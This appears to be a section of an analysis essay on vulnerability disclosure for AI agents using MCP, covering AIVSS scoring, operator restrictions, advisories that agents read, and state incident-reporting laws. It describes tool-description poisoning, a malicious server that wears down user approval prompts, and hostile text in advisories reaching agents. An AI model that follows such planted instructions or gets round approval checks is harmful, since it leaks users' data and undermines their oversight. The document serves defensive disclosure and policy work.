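OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). According to an unsigned summary, *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, it starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds factors such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. The result is still a number from 0 to 10. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

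This puts the right facts into the score, but whoever publishes an advisory usually doesn't know them because they are specific to each deployment. It also risks double counting, since an analyst who assumed the worst case for CVSS has already assumed powerful tools. A second number on the same scale could confuse people used to the first. GitLab's notice on the lockdown bug, published three months after AIVSS 0.8, gives only a CVSS score.

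AIVSS therefore seems more useful to operators ranking their own agents than to CNAs. A CNA could help operators by listing the permissions that make the attack serious.

A flaw's severity score should exclude the attack's success rate, because an attacker can retry or send the same text to many agents. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of working, a thousand attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. Including a low rate would make the flaw look minor even though a single success could cause severe harm.

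### Restrictions on the agent

Until a better defence exists, operators can limit what a misled agent can do. The developer Simon Willison, whom DevClass quotes, calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops this kind of leak.

| Restriction | What it limits | Cost | Who has tried it |
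|---|---|---|---|
| One repository per session | Private data | Jobs that span repositories fail | Invariant, in its own product |
| Lockdown mode | Malicious instructions | Outsiders' bug reports disappear | GitHub, as an option |
| Blocking secrets in tool calls | The way out | Other private information gets through | GitHub, by default |
| Loading only chosen tools | Whatever the missing tools could do | Someone has to choose them | GitHub, as an option |
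| Approval of each call | The way out | Users stop reading the prompts | Claude Desktop, by default |

User approval is the easiest safeguard to add and probably the easiest to weaken through repeated requests. The *mcp-security-workshop* catalogue includes an attack described by Palo Alto Networks, in which a malicious server keeps triggering requests until the user chooses "Always Allow". Approval works better if the host asks only about risky actions and shows everything the agent is about to send.

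Disabling a tool is more dependable because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention. GitHub introduced tool selection partly to save space in the model's context, but it's also a security measure. Someone who needs only two tools, for reading files and pull requests, no longer has to load 27.

Scanning descriptions is a weaker restriction. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected only 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they named another tool. It may still be useful as one check among several.

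Operators can lift a restriction imposed for an ordinary flaw once they install the patch, but a flaw that depends on how a model behaves may never have a patch that justifies doing so. The advisory should therefore state what evidence would justify lifting the restriction, such as an attack success rate below a stated level on a named test. Without such a condition, operators will either keep the restriction forever or drop it when somebody complains.

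### Advisories that agents can read

Coding agents increasingly read security notices on a developer's behalf. An advisory on tool poisoning may quote the hostile text, which puts the attack in the context of any agent that reads it. Invariant's original post prints two complete poisoned tool descriptions. Such material also ends up in other collections. For example, the AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reproduces Invariant's later post.

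Leaving the hostile text out of an advisory makes it harder for defenders to test their own systems. CSET's *Securing AI* argues that disclosures about machine learning should put more effort into working exploits, because defenders often can't tell whether they are vulnerable without trying one. The advisory could describe the attack in words and put the test text in a separate file that a person would have to download on purpose.

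Instructions for fixing a flaw can also look like an attack. Atlassian's retirement notice looked like one because it contained instructions for what the agent should say to the user. An advisory can avoid this by giving the affected versions, the fixed version and the recommended action as data fields. Ordinary software can then compare the versions and propose an update without a model having to interpret free text. The CVE format already covers part of this, but has no obvious place for a temporary rule such as "disable this tool".

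GitHub has tried a narrower version, in which its server blocks a secret and sends back a response that an agent can use. The host should still require a person's approval before an agent changes software because of an advisory, since an attacker could publish a false one.

### Harms outside security

A poisoned description can do harm without stealing anything, for example by leading a shopping agent to favour one seller or a health assistant to give bad advice. Some of these cases might count as a loss of integrity, but a CNA would have trouble naming the security policy they violate.

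*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) criticises the reporting of such harms as ad hoc and takes coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a model. Longpre and Appel want the same coordination centre to take these reports, and they ask companies to extend their bug bounties, which often cover only security, to safety and trustworthiness. People can already record incidents publicly in the AI Incident Database, but doing so doesn't oblige anyone to fix the cause.

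A wider scope would bring more reports and more disagreement about what counts as a flaw. MCP's maintainers are poorly placed to judge whether medical advice is sound or sellers are treated fairly. They should pass such reports to the host and the model's developer, and consider only whether the protocol could make the behaviour easier to notice or prevent.

#### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

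Two state laws require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. These laws would rarely cover a flaw in a protocol, because they don't apply to people who maintain a specification or run a server. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in November 2026.

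California's definition mainly covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's law follows California's closely. Discovering that MCP allows tool poisoning wouldn't meet this definition, and neither would the leak of one user's private repositories.

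If attackers used poisoned tools to make a developer's model attack a hospital network, for example, and the harm was large enough, the developer might have to report it, even though the protocol played a part. But the report would go to the state of California, which exempts such reports from its public records law, so MCP's maintainers might not learn of the attack unless the developer also told them directly.
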